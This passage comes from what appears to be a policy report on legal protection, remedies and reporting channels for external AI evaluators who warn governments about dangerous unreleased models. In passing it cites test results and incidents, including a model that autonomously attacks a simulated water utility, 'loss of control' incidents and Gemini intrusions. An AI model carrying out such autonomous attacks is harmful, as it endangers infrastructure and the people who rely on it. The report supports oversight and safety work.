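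None of that money would go to the evaluator. The penalty might also be unconstitutional, because the Labor Department would impose it itself after a hearing without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial. It is unclear whether courts would extend that decision to retaliation. Congress could avoid the risk by requiring the department to ask a federal court for the penalty.

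Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect few prosecutions but want the threat to influence individual managers, who do not pay the company's fines. Criminal penalties seem poorly suited to decisions about access, because those decisions often have mixed motives and an executive who feared prison for not renewing a pilot might never approve one.

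### Remedies that would fit an evaluator

Restoring an evaluator's access would be the closest equivalent to giving an employee their job back. A court could order the developer to let the evaluator finish an interrupted test on the original terms. The developer may have released or replaced the model by the time of the ruling, so the court should also be able to order access to the next comparable model. The order should last for a fixed period, perhaps the time the evaluator lost, because no court can supervise a research partnership indefinitely. If the two sides can no longer work together, the developer could give access to a different independent evaluator and compensate the first.

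An injunction could preserve an evaluator's access to a model while the case continues. Gitau and colleagues propose one modelled on section 98.7 of California's Labor Code, which lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for temporary relief after finding reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. They say that the bill now offers relief only after a whistleblower wins. This slightly understates the relief available, because the airline law lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement before a final decision. But reinstatement does not clearly include access to a model, so evaluators would still benefit from the amendment. In a six-week pilot, an injunction may be the only remedy that arrives in time. Both the evaluator and the Labor Department should be able to ask for one.

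A court that grants an injunction has to consider security. If the developer has credible evidence that a particular tester leaked secrets, the order could exclude her but preserve her colleagues' access. It could also require the developer to keep the logs and the version of the model that the report concerns, which puts little burden on the developer and keeps the evidence available for officials.

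Damages paid to the organisation could cover work it can no longer use. If five staff members, each costing the nonprofit $4,000 a week, spend six weeks on a test that the developer then blocks, the wasted staff time alone comes to $120,000. The nonprofit may also lose a grant that depended on the project, though that is harder to prove. Because much of the harm is to its future work, a fixed minimum award would be useful. It should be high enough to pay for a lawyer, since a small organisation may otherwise be unable to bring the case.

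Under Caroline Siegel-Singh's proposal to pool the money that pays evaluators, an evaluator that lost one developer's fees after reporting a risk could keep its staff. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Part of any penalty for retaliation could go into the fund. But the fund would not replace access to an unreleased model, so it would help a commercial tester more than a nonprofit that already refuses fees.

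Restored access and early injunctions seem to be the most valuable remedies for unpaid partners and embedded evaluators. They also interfere most with a developer's business, so developers' objections matter most for these remedies.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to control who sees their models and what those people may disclose. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies would have less reason to invest in research if reports exposed their secrets to rivals. Each outsider with access also makes security harder, and a developer may need to revoke someone's access quickly on incomplete evidence.

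These security concerns justify limiting where an evaluator may take a report, for example to a designated government office, as the institute suggests, but they do not justify blocking the report altogether. That office could also suffer leaks and thefts, but the evaluator could reduce the risk by sending only what officials need to understand the danger.

Developers also have a claim to choose their own evaluators. Working with an evaluator takes staff time and trust, and a company may want to change evaluators because the work was poor or it needs different skills. It might reasonably resent a court order to readmit an organisation that had just reported it to the government.

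Under a ban on retaliation, the developer could still end an agreement for cost, quality or a proven breach of security, just as an employer may dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct. It could also protect itself by agreeing on an end date at the start and writing down how it will decide on renewal. The ban would only stop the developer from ending the relationship because the evaluator reported a risk to government, and the public has a strong interest in preventing that.

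A developer can avoid all these duties by inviting no evaluators. In the United States most pre-release testing is still voluntary, and the White House accord is unenforceable. A company that feared a 90-day presumption, a large penalty and court-ordered access might offer shorter pilots to fewer organisations. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect would be. The risk is a serious reason to keep the presumption rebuttable and to limit how long courts can order access, but a weak reason not to ban clauses that deter reporting or lawsuits over protected reports, because those bans would place almost no burden on an honest developer.

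If developers had to use an outside evaluator, they could no longer go without one, but they could still favour organisations that had never reported anyone. A public body could prevent this by assigning the evaluators, but developers would then have less say over who examines their most sensitive systems.

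## Receiving reports, and whether auditors must make them

A protected report is useful only if an official can understand it, check it and get somebody to act in time. This is the job of a receiving body, the government office that takes in a report, protects its source and decides who must act on it. Bullock and Arnold suggest that handling reports well may matter even more than protecting the people who make them, because by default there might be no clear chain of command for processing a warning or sharing it securely. They recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI. A legislature could also require some auditors to report what they find.

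### The coordinator model

The 2024 proposal for a US clearinghouse divides the work among three groups. Finders, who can be developers, contracted evaluators, independent researchers or government testers, discover a dangerous capability. A coordinator collects their reports, sorts them and forwards the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for a threatened industry. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers privately tell a software company about a flaw so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it.

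In the proposal's cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can autonomously find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find weaknesses in several industries so operators can fix them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

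The scenario shows the value of an early report, but it avoids the hardest problems. The developer is the one who finds the risk, so nobody needs protection or disputes the result. If the finder were the tester with the water-utility finding, the coordinator would have to hide her identity, get access to a model whose developer had not disclosed the problem, and decide between two conflicting expert accounts. The proposal concedes that there is no clear way to settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a developer about how serious a finding is.

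The proposal estimates that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This estimate comes from the budget of a CISA team that handles software flaws, so it is probably too low for an office that has to repeat evaluators' tests on frontier models.

### From intake to feedback

The office first needs to give evaluators an encrypted channel for their reports and a standard form for recording the model's version, the number of runs and the test conditions. AI specialists should read the reports, because the staff of general government hotlines may not recognise a serious result. The 2024 proposal would give known evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue. This would save time, but the signature identifies the sender to the office, so anonymous testers would have to wait longer or persuade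 the staff with strong evidence.

The office should store the reporter's name separately from the finding and let only a few people see the name. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive forbids authorities to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case. Authorities must normally warn her before they make such a disclosure.

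Technical triage means deciding what kind of danger the report describes, how urgent it is and whether the evidence is sound. The proposal recommends adapting a system that CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". This suits AI findings better than a severity score, because a moderately dangerous model that is about to launch may need attention before a very dangerous one to which the developer has restricted access. The office should also repeat the evaluator's test where possible.

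The developer should then have a chance to respond. It may have added a safeguard that the evaluator never saw, or know that the test used an outdated version. The office could set a deadline of a day or two for responding to an urgent report and tell the developer to preserve its records. The office should delay contacting the developer only if doing so would expose the reporter or lead to the loss of evidence.

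If the danger seems real, the office has to pass the report to an agency that can act. The proposal would name a lead agency for each kind of risk in advance and leave the coordinator in charge of risks that aren't clearly any agency's responsibility, such as a model acting autonomously. A sensible extra rule would keep the coordinator responsible for every report until another agency accepts it in writing. Otherwise the water-utility finding could wait at the second agency while the model launches.

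Finally, the reporter needs feedback to decide sensibly whether to try another office. The office may have to withhold details of an investigation, but it can tell her whether it understood the finding and whether anyone is acting on it.

### Three possible hosts

No existing American office combines technical expertise, reliable secrecy and power over developers. The EU AI Office comes closest, but it covers only models within the scope of EU law.

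| Office | Expertise | Secrecy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models itself | Already handles developers' confidential material | None over developers; its agreements are voluntary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergency response; would need help with AI | State law keeps AI incident reports out of public records | Collects reports; the Attorney General enforces the law |
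| EU AI Office | Supervises developers of general-purpose models | Anonymous inbox; needs consent to share identifying information | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can restrict them and impose fines |

The 2024 proposal listed CAISI's predecessor as a body that could receive reports, partly because it belonged to a standards agency rather than a regulator, so companies might worry less about reporting to it. That helps when a company reports on its own model. But when an evaluator reports a company, CAISI, like the evaluator, depends on that company's goodwill for its next test. Congress could remove this dependence by giving CAISI a legal right to test frontier models.

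California's office already receives incident reports under the California Legislature's *SB 53*. According to its official digest, the law exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: critical safety incident reports, developers' assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by covered employees. An external evaluator's warning about a danger that has not yet caused an incident does not clearly fit any of these categories. A more general exemption might still keep the warning secret, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding evaluators' reports to the list.

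The state Attorney General has more power, but reporting to him is riskier for an evaluator who wants to stay anonymous. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he used an evaluator's report as evidence in such a case, the court might order him to show it to the developer.

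GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification is difficult without access to unreleased models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that New York has launched a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists, but that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A programme like this could help judge an evaluator's evidence, but could not repeat the test before launch unless the developer cooperated.

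The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI, suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". That is one writer's forecast, but emergency powers would be of little use if nobody at the department could tell a real warning from a faulty test.

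In the United States, CAISI should probably receive and check reports, while a separate official holds the power to act on them. Evaluators would have one place to report, and developers would know that the people reading their secrets were not preparing a lawsuit against them.

### When only six people could have sent the report

Removing a tester's name from a report protects them only if many people could have written it. If a report came from Apollo's six-person pilot at OpenAI, a random guess would identify the reporter one time in six, and OpenAI could improve those odds by checking who had asked for the relevant data.

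The office can hide the source better by producing its own evidence. If CAISI repeated the water-utility test, it could confront the developer with the new result and never mention the nonprofit's. This takes time and access, and the developer might still wonder why CAISI chose that test that week. The office could also ask every frontier developer at once for its results on attacks against water systems. This would conceal which company the report concerned, and might reveal that others had the same problem.

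Sometimes neither method will work. Before contacting the developer, the office should then tell the reporter how likely the developer is to identify her, and let her decide whether the office should go ahead, unless the danger is too urgent to wait for her answer. It should also give her a dated receipt. If the developer later ends her nonprofit's access, the receipt will prove that the report came first, though she will still need evidence that the developer knew or suspected that she had reported.

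### Reports with hazardous contents

An evaluator's best evidence may also be useful to an attacker. The transcript of the water-utility test contains a working plan, and a biological test might produce instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. An office that collected such material from every evaluator would become an attractive target for spies and criminals.

The safest intake form would ask for the kind of danger, the success rate and the likely scale of harm, but not the method. The office could then arrange for a few specialists to inspect the full evidence, perhaps on the evaluator's premises. The 2024 proposal recommends collecting only the minimum needed to route a report. For the water-utility finding, the coordinator would need to know which type of control system the model attacks, but only the agency fixing that system would need the steps of the attack.

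Some findings also create legal problems for the person who reports them. The proposal gives the example of a model that correctly infers classified nuclear information, which could expose its user to prosecution for receiving or mishandling secrets. Some capabilities could be confirmed only by committing a crime, such as making a controlled substance from the model's instructions. A statute should therefore let evaluators pass such findings to the receiving body without penalty and leave any dangerous testing to a laboratory with the right licences.

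### Three months is too long before a launch

Under the Whistleblowing Directive, a national authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six months in justified cases. An authority may act faster, but these limits are poorly suited to pre-release testing, even if they seem reasonable for investigating, say, a company's tax arrangements.

Suppose the tester reports the water-utility finding on 1 December and the developer plans to launch on 8 December. The authority could meet its first deadline by acknowledging the report on launch day. It could then wait until 1 March to tell her what it had done, by which time the model would have been on sale for 12 weeks.

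Developers face much shorter deadlines. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If a government expects a developer to recognise and report an incident within a day, it could reasonably read an evaluator's urgent warning within a day too.

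A receiving body should therefore have a fast track for reports about a launch or a danger already under way. It could contact the reporter the same day, finish triage within 48 hours and tell her before the launch whether it is acting. The slower EU limits could remain for other reports. To stop reporters from marking every warning urgent, the body could ask them for the launch date and why waiting would increase the harm.

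### Public disclosure as a last resort

Public disclosure can work when a government office cannot or will not act, or is too close to the companies it supervises. Customers can avoid a dangerous product, utilities can prepare for an attack, and legislators can ask questions. But nobody can withdraw a published attack plan, and a mistaken warning can damage a developer before the developer can respond. The 2024 proposal notes that finders may go public too early because they lack a trusted official channel, so a good receiving body should make public disclosure less common.

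Advocates of whistleblower protection disagree about how far the law should cover public disclosure, and even two papers that AIWI published in July 2026 differ on it. Senator Grassley's bill does not list journalists among its permitted recipients. The EU Directive protects a whistleblower who goes public after an authority fails to act in time, but the time limit is at least three months. An evaluator who wanted to warn people before a launch would therefore normally have to rely on the separate exception for imminent danger.

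A reasonable rule would protect an evaluator who goes public after the receiving body misses its fast-track deadline, or when serious harm is too close for any office to respond in time. It would cover a description of the danger but not the instructions for causing it. For example, the evaluator could say that an unreleased model had planned a working attack on a water utility, and name the developer, but could not publish the transcript. This would still reveal confidential information, so developers would have good reason to oppose the rule. They could avoid most such disclosures by supporting an office that answers quickly.

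The rule could also require her to try a second official recipient first, such as a legislative committee, if there is time. That would help when the first office is slow or timid, and it would carry much less risk of informing an attacker.

### What financial auditors must report

An evaluator with a right to report may choose whether to do so, and the law protects her if she does. If she has a duty to report, she must do so and can face a penalty for staying silent. Financial auditors are the obvious comparison, and Transparency Coalition predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like accounting firms.

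Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what the auditor of a public company must do about possible illegal acts:

1. If the auditor finds signs of an illegal act, it must determine whether one is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts.
2. It must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
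3. It must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company must then notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

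The last two steps are fast, but the first three have no fixed deadline, so months could pass before the SEC receives a report. Private parties cannot sue the auditing firm over the findings in its report to the board or the SEC, but the company can still replace the firm. Section 10A also covers only illegal acts, so it would normally exclude a model's ability to plan an attack on a water utility.

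British law allows the auditors of banks, insurers and other authorised financial firms to report information to regulators, and sometimes requires them to. Under section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an auditor who gives a regulator information in good faith does not breach any duty to the client if she reasonably believes the information is relevant to the regulator's work, whether or not the regulator asked for it. Regulations from 2001 require auditors to report certain serious matters, such as a suspected breach of the rules that may be of material significance to the regulator.

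Other sections of the British Act deal with how a client might respond. Auditors have a right to see the firm's books and to require explanations from its officers, and it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly give them materially false information. An auditor whom the client removes or does not reappoint must tell the regulator without delay. That last rule would be especially useful for AI evaluators. A developer could still drop an evaluator, but the regulator would learn of every non-renewal and could ask why an evaluator had left soon after a critical finding.

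### Arguments for and against a duty

The best argument for a duty to report is that it removes the choice for which a tester might be punished. If reporting the water-utility finding is optional, the developer can blame her for reporting it and look for a more discreet evaluator next time. Replacing her should gain the developer little if every auditor must report such a finding. A duty also gives her employer less reason to stop her, because silence would put the organisation at legal risk.

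A duty to report could also help with confidentiality, because a report would then fall within the exception for legally required disclosures in OpenAI's published terms. That exception also lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding, so the statute should explicitly allow auditors to report without first warning the developer.

An auditor with a duty to report still has to decide whether a finding is serious enough, and a developer may favour auditors who tend to decide that it is not. A duty to report therefore needs the same ban on retaliation as a right to report.

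Opponents of a duty to report can fairly say that it will make developers tell auditors less. An engineer may explain a failed safeguard to METR because she wants help fixing it. If she knows that METR must report the failure to government, she may say nothing or ask a lawyer to answer. No one knows how often this would happen. The British rules on access and false statements suggest a partial remedy, but they work because regulated firms must have an auditor, while a developer that invites an evaluator voluntarily can end the invitation.

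The other risk is that auditors report too much. An auditor who can be fined for missing a serious danger, but not for sending a trivial warning, will sensibly report anything doubtful. Suppose ten auditors each record 200 worrying results a year, five of them serious. If they reported everything, the office would receive 2,000 reports, twice the maximum in the 2024 proposal, and only 50 would be serious.

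These problems are reasons to combine a narrow duty to report with a broad right to do so. Auditors whom developers are legally required to use would have to report a grave danger if the developer had not dealt with it within a few days or before launch, whichever came first. They could choose to report any other substantial danger, and the law would protect them in both cases. Voluntary evaluators and independent researchers would have the right to report but no duty. Penalties should apply only to auditors who knowingly stay silent, because honest experts will disagree about which dangers are grave.

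A condition about the developer's response makes more sense in a duty to report than in Grassley's bill, because it would limit only what the auditor must report. She could still choose to report earlier.

### California's two auditor laws

Neither of the auditor laws that California enacted in September 2026 requires auditors to report new risks to government. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry by January 2029, after which auditors must register before conducting a covered AI audit. The auditor gives its report to the company it audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public may report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, but the digest describes no similar channel for auditors to report misconduct by developers.

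Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not prevent its employees from engaging in specified whistleblowing or retaliate against them for it. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. This would help an employee whose firm tried to silence her in order to keep a client, but it does not restrain the client.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. That ban no longer appears in the digest of the enacted law, but an auditor should check the operative text before sending confidential material to an official.

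SB 813 lets the agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) limits the required contents to the organisation's standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The organisation may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. An earlier version would also have required the report to address whether existing measures were adequate to mitigate observed and potential risks, which would have given the state at least a yearly view of what auditors were finding.

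SB 813 neither forbids an organisation from reporting a danger nor protects it for doing so. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, and consider conduct that reasonably calls an organisation's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. Under these procedures, a developer could complain that an auditor who broke a confidentiality agreement to warn an official had shown a lack of integrity. The agency should state in its procedures that a report based on reasonable belief is never a ground for losing a designation.

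Many evaluators may fall outside both laws. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. Testing whether a model can attack a water utility is not clearly such an audit. SB 813 also states expressly that no developer has to hire a verification organisation.

### Illinois SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor under SB 315 should check whether the enacted text requires her to send findings to the state, whether it overrides her access agreement and whether it bars retaliation by the developer. If it does none of these, she will probably have only the Illinois Whistleblower Act to rely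 on.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their compliance with their own safety frameworks, according to BillTrack50. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. This organisation would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and would have access to unredacted material, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee these organisations.

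According to the same summary, critical safety incidents would be reported to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. These rules could give the government information about internal models that an evaluator might otherwise be the only outsider to see, but they mostly depend on the developer recognising and admitting the risk.

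The bill's forerunner, a draft from June 2026, was clearer about how verifiers would report to government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, verification organisations would have reported their audits to CAISI. The contents page of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts independent verification and whistleblower protections under one heading. That pairing is sensible, and any new version of the FRONTIER Act should specify what a verifier must report, what else it may report and how the law protects both the organisation and its staff.

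The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like Grassley's bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would bring California much closer to a reporting duty. The Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposal as independent testing and verification of models throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state.

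The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The organisations would have to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. If regulators routinely received all findings, an auditor would not have to decide which were serious enough to report, and a developer could not easily blame her for sending one. The state would need enough specialists to read the findings. It should also require auditors to report urgent findings immediately, since a complete report after launch would not have helped with the water-utility attack.

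CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other recommendations that affect evaluators. State officials might assign auditors to developers, which would stop a developer from punishing an auditor by hiring someone else. The developer could still answer the auditor's questions slowly or restrict what the auditor sees. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Lawmakers might consider spending part of the surcharge on the office that reads the auditors' findings.

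Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and to former employees, including people who report a danger after a developer has dismissed them. But "contractors" may not include the staff of a verification organisation, and probably leaves out unpaid partners such as METR. California could therefore require auditors to hand over their most damaging findings without protecting the auditors from the companies concerned. The implementing bill should name verification organisations, their employees and other evaluators with an access agreement as protected.

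The proposed 48-hour deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents might not ensure that the state hears quickly about incidents an evaluator discovers. Irregular apparently didn't tell Google about Gemini's May intrusions until the end of July. If the 48 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, the state could still wait more than two months to hear about a similar case. A matching deadline for auditors, who could report to the state and the developer at the same time, would prevent that delay.

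State officials could also order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. An evaluator's report could well be the main evidence for such an order, so the state would need a way to show a judge the finding without revealing a hazardous method or, where possible, the tester's name.

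None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

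## Steps for an evaluator who finds a serious risk, with a worked case

Until such proposals become law, an evaluator's protection depends mostly on her organisation's access agreement and on how carefully she handles what she finds.

### Terms to seek before testing

The most useful public list of terms is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want embedded evaluators to be independent of the developer, open about their methods and safe from retaliation, with the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff. They also want each developer to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public. Most of these terms would suit any access agreement.

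The letter contains no express right to report to government. The signatories ask for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and "other privileged oversight bodies". A government office might be such a body, but a developer could argue that the phrase means only its own committees. An evaluator should therefore ask for a clause that permits reports to any government body, in any country. The clause should cover the organisation and its staff, let them hand over evidence, and not require them to notify the developer.

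If an evaluator can win only one term, it should probably be this one. A right to publish is less useful in an emergency, because the most important evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

Editorial control is harder to get, especially for a new evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, and that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. A small nonprofit signing its first agreement will probably get weaker terms than METR has.

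Even METR's terms allow heavy redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

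Those rights have some practical value. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might not have been able to make that disagreement public.

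The agreement should also give the developer a fixed period to reply to findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The letter's signatories want a time limit on redactions but don't propose a number of days. Ten working days seems reasonable for an ordinary report, and two days when a release is close. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish. The reply period should never delay a report to government.

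The last term is a promise that the developer will not end the evaluator's access because of good-faith reports. The signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1, the written standard the letter cites as a model, cannot address how the prospect of future access shapes current evaluations. He has a point, since a developer is unlikely to promise access to a model it has not yet built. But a contract can restrict how the developer ends the current arrangement. It could set an end date, list the permitted reasons for ending access sooner, and require 60 days' written notice, during which the evaluator keeps working.

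The evaluator should also check its own conflicts of interest before it starts, because a developer that wants to discredit a report will look for them. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "No" for its Anthropic assessment although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The evaluator should record any job talks, recent consulting and family shareholdings.

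### The order of action after a finding

1. Preserve the evidence. A developer can end access within hours, and the evaluator may then lose the logs. She should record the model version, settings, prompts and number of runs, and write a dated account of what she saw. She should keep copies only where the agreement allows, because a reporting law may not excuse her for taking files without permission. If she can't keep copies, she can note where each log is stored so that an official can ask for it. She should also tell few colleagues. METR (2026) sorts its own information into six confidentiality levels, partly to limit who knows what.

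2. Repeat the test. A faulty environment can produce an alarming result, so a colleague should ideally set up the second round separately. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their assumptions and validity conditions, which would tell an official whether a later model update has made the result out of date. When a launch is days away, one day of repeat runs is probably enough, and she can send further results later.

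3. Separate the hazardous detail from the summary. The transcript and method go in an annex for specialists. She can then show the summary to lawyers, managers and officials without also giving them instructions for an attack.

4. Take legal advice before anything leaves the organisation. The lawyer should work out which law might cover the report, which recipients it lists, and whether the tester or her organisation should send it. A nonprofit's lawyer acts for the nonprofit, so a tester whose employer would rather stay silent needs her own.

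5. Tell the developer and set a deadline. It may know of an error or a new safeguard, and it can delay the launch faster than any government. The message should go to someone senior enough to do that. It should ask for corrections by a date and avoid any threat, since the EU Code of Practice withholds its promise from evaluators who threaten developers with their findings.

6. Choose the receiving body. The office should be on the relevant law's list and able to understand the result. Where no office has both expertise and power, she can send the same summary to two, such as CAISI and California's Attorney General. She should ask each for a dated receipt.

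7. Record how the developer treats the organisation afterwards. This works only if the record begins before the report. If the developer used to answer data requests in two days and now takes nine, a log will show the change. The log should continue at least until the developer has chosen evaluators for its next model.

### When to tell the government first

Telling the developer first is unwise if the developer would probably destroy evidence or cut off access before the evaluator could repeat the test. It is also unwise if the evaluator has found that senior managers are deliberately hiding a danger, because the warning would go to the people responsible. A warning could also expose an employee who explained the problem in confidence. If harm could happen within hours, giving the developer even a short deadline to respond wastes time.

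An omission from a draft is a weaker reason to keep the warning secret from the developer, since the drafter may have made a mistake. In doubtful cases, the evaluator can tell the developer and the government on the same day, which lets the developer reply without delaying the warning.

Sometimes the developer will already know what the evaluator has found. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams at work. An evaluator under observation should assume that the developer may learn of a result as soon as she does, so she should choose a lawyer and the office that will receive her report before testing starts.

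### Legal and technical help

AIWI runs services for people at AI companies who have concerns. Gitau and colleagues write that its Contact Hub helps them find specialised legal and financial support, much of it free. AIWI also offers Defense Grants for AI Whistleblowers and guidance on digital privacy.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets a person question independent experts anonymously over a secure platform. The person and AIWI choose the experts together, and the service is meant for questions that reveal nothing confidential. A tester could ask whether a model is a serious danger if it disrupts a simulated water system without human direction in one run out of six. She should not include the transcript or name the model. The outside opinion would also be evidence that her belief was reasonable.

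AIWI describes these services as help for "insiders" and does not mention external evaluators. A tester should ask before an emergency whether she qualifies, and a nonprofit should ask whether organisations can receive any of the grants. Other evaluators could also offer technical advice, but showing them the result would usually breach the access agreement.

### A worked case

This case is invented. A California nonprofit is testing an unreleased model without pay. The developer is privately held, and the nonprofit has no federal contract or grant. In 40 runs, the model successfully attacked a simulated water utility seven times without human direction. Ten days before release, the developer sends the nonprofit its draft safety report to check. The draft includes the nonprofit's milder results but omits the successful attacks.

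- Day 0: The tester who ran the attacks saves what the agreement lets her keep. A colleague rebuilds the environment and starts another 40 runs.
- Day 1: The second round produces six successes, making 13 in 80, or about 16%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 26%, but the first result was clearly not a fluke. After talking to a lawyer, the tester asks the developer's head of safety to correct or explain the omission by the end of day 2.
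- Day 2: The developer replies that it has since improved the model's safeguards. It offers neither evidence nor a new test.
- Day 3: The tester sends a two-page summary to CAISI and the state Attorney General. She sends it in her own name, with the nonprofit's approval, because the trade-secret immunity would not cover the nonprofit.
- Day 10: The developer releases the model and publishes the safety report without the result.
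- Day 20: The Attorney General's office asks the developer about its tests on water systems.
- Day 41: The developer ends the nonprofit's access five months early, citing new testing priorities.

The tester still has her job, and the developer has not sued. The table covers dismissal and a lawsuit because she would have had to consider both on day 3. The EU row covers a variant of the case in which she works at the nonprofit's Dublin office under an Irish contract, the release includes the EU, and she also sent the summary to the EU AI Office.

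| Law | If the nonprofit had fired her for reporting, could she claim? | Could the developer win a lawsuit over the disclosure? | Is there a claim against the developer for the lost access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present federal law | No | Uncertain. She is probably immune from a trade-secret claim, but a contract claim remains possible | No |
| California law | Uncertain. She needs reasonable cause to believe the developer broke a law, and the safety report was still a draft | Uncertain. She could ask a court to dismiss a state-law claim early, but a strong contract claim would survive | No |
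| EU Directive, with the Irish contract | Uncertain, probably yes. She must have reasonably believed that a breach was very likely | Uncertain, probably not, if she disclosed only what was necessary | Uncertain, probably yes, for both her and the nonprofit. A court might award money but not restore access |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced | Uncertain, probably yes, if she reasonably believed that the developer's response to the danger was inadequate | Uncertain. The bill does not clearly cancel promises made to a developer that is not her employer | No |
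| The Act with AIWI's changes | Uncertain, probably yes. She would no longer have to criticise the response | Uncertain, probably not | Uncertain, probably yes, for both. Restored access is doubtful |

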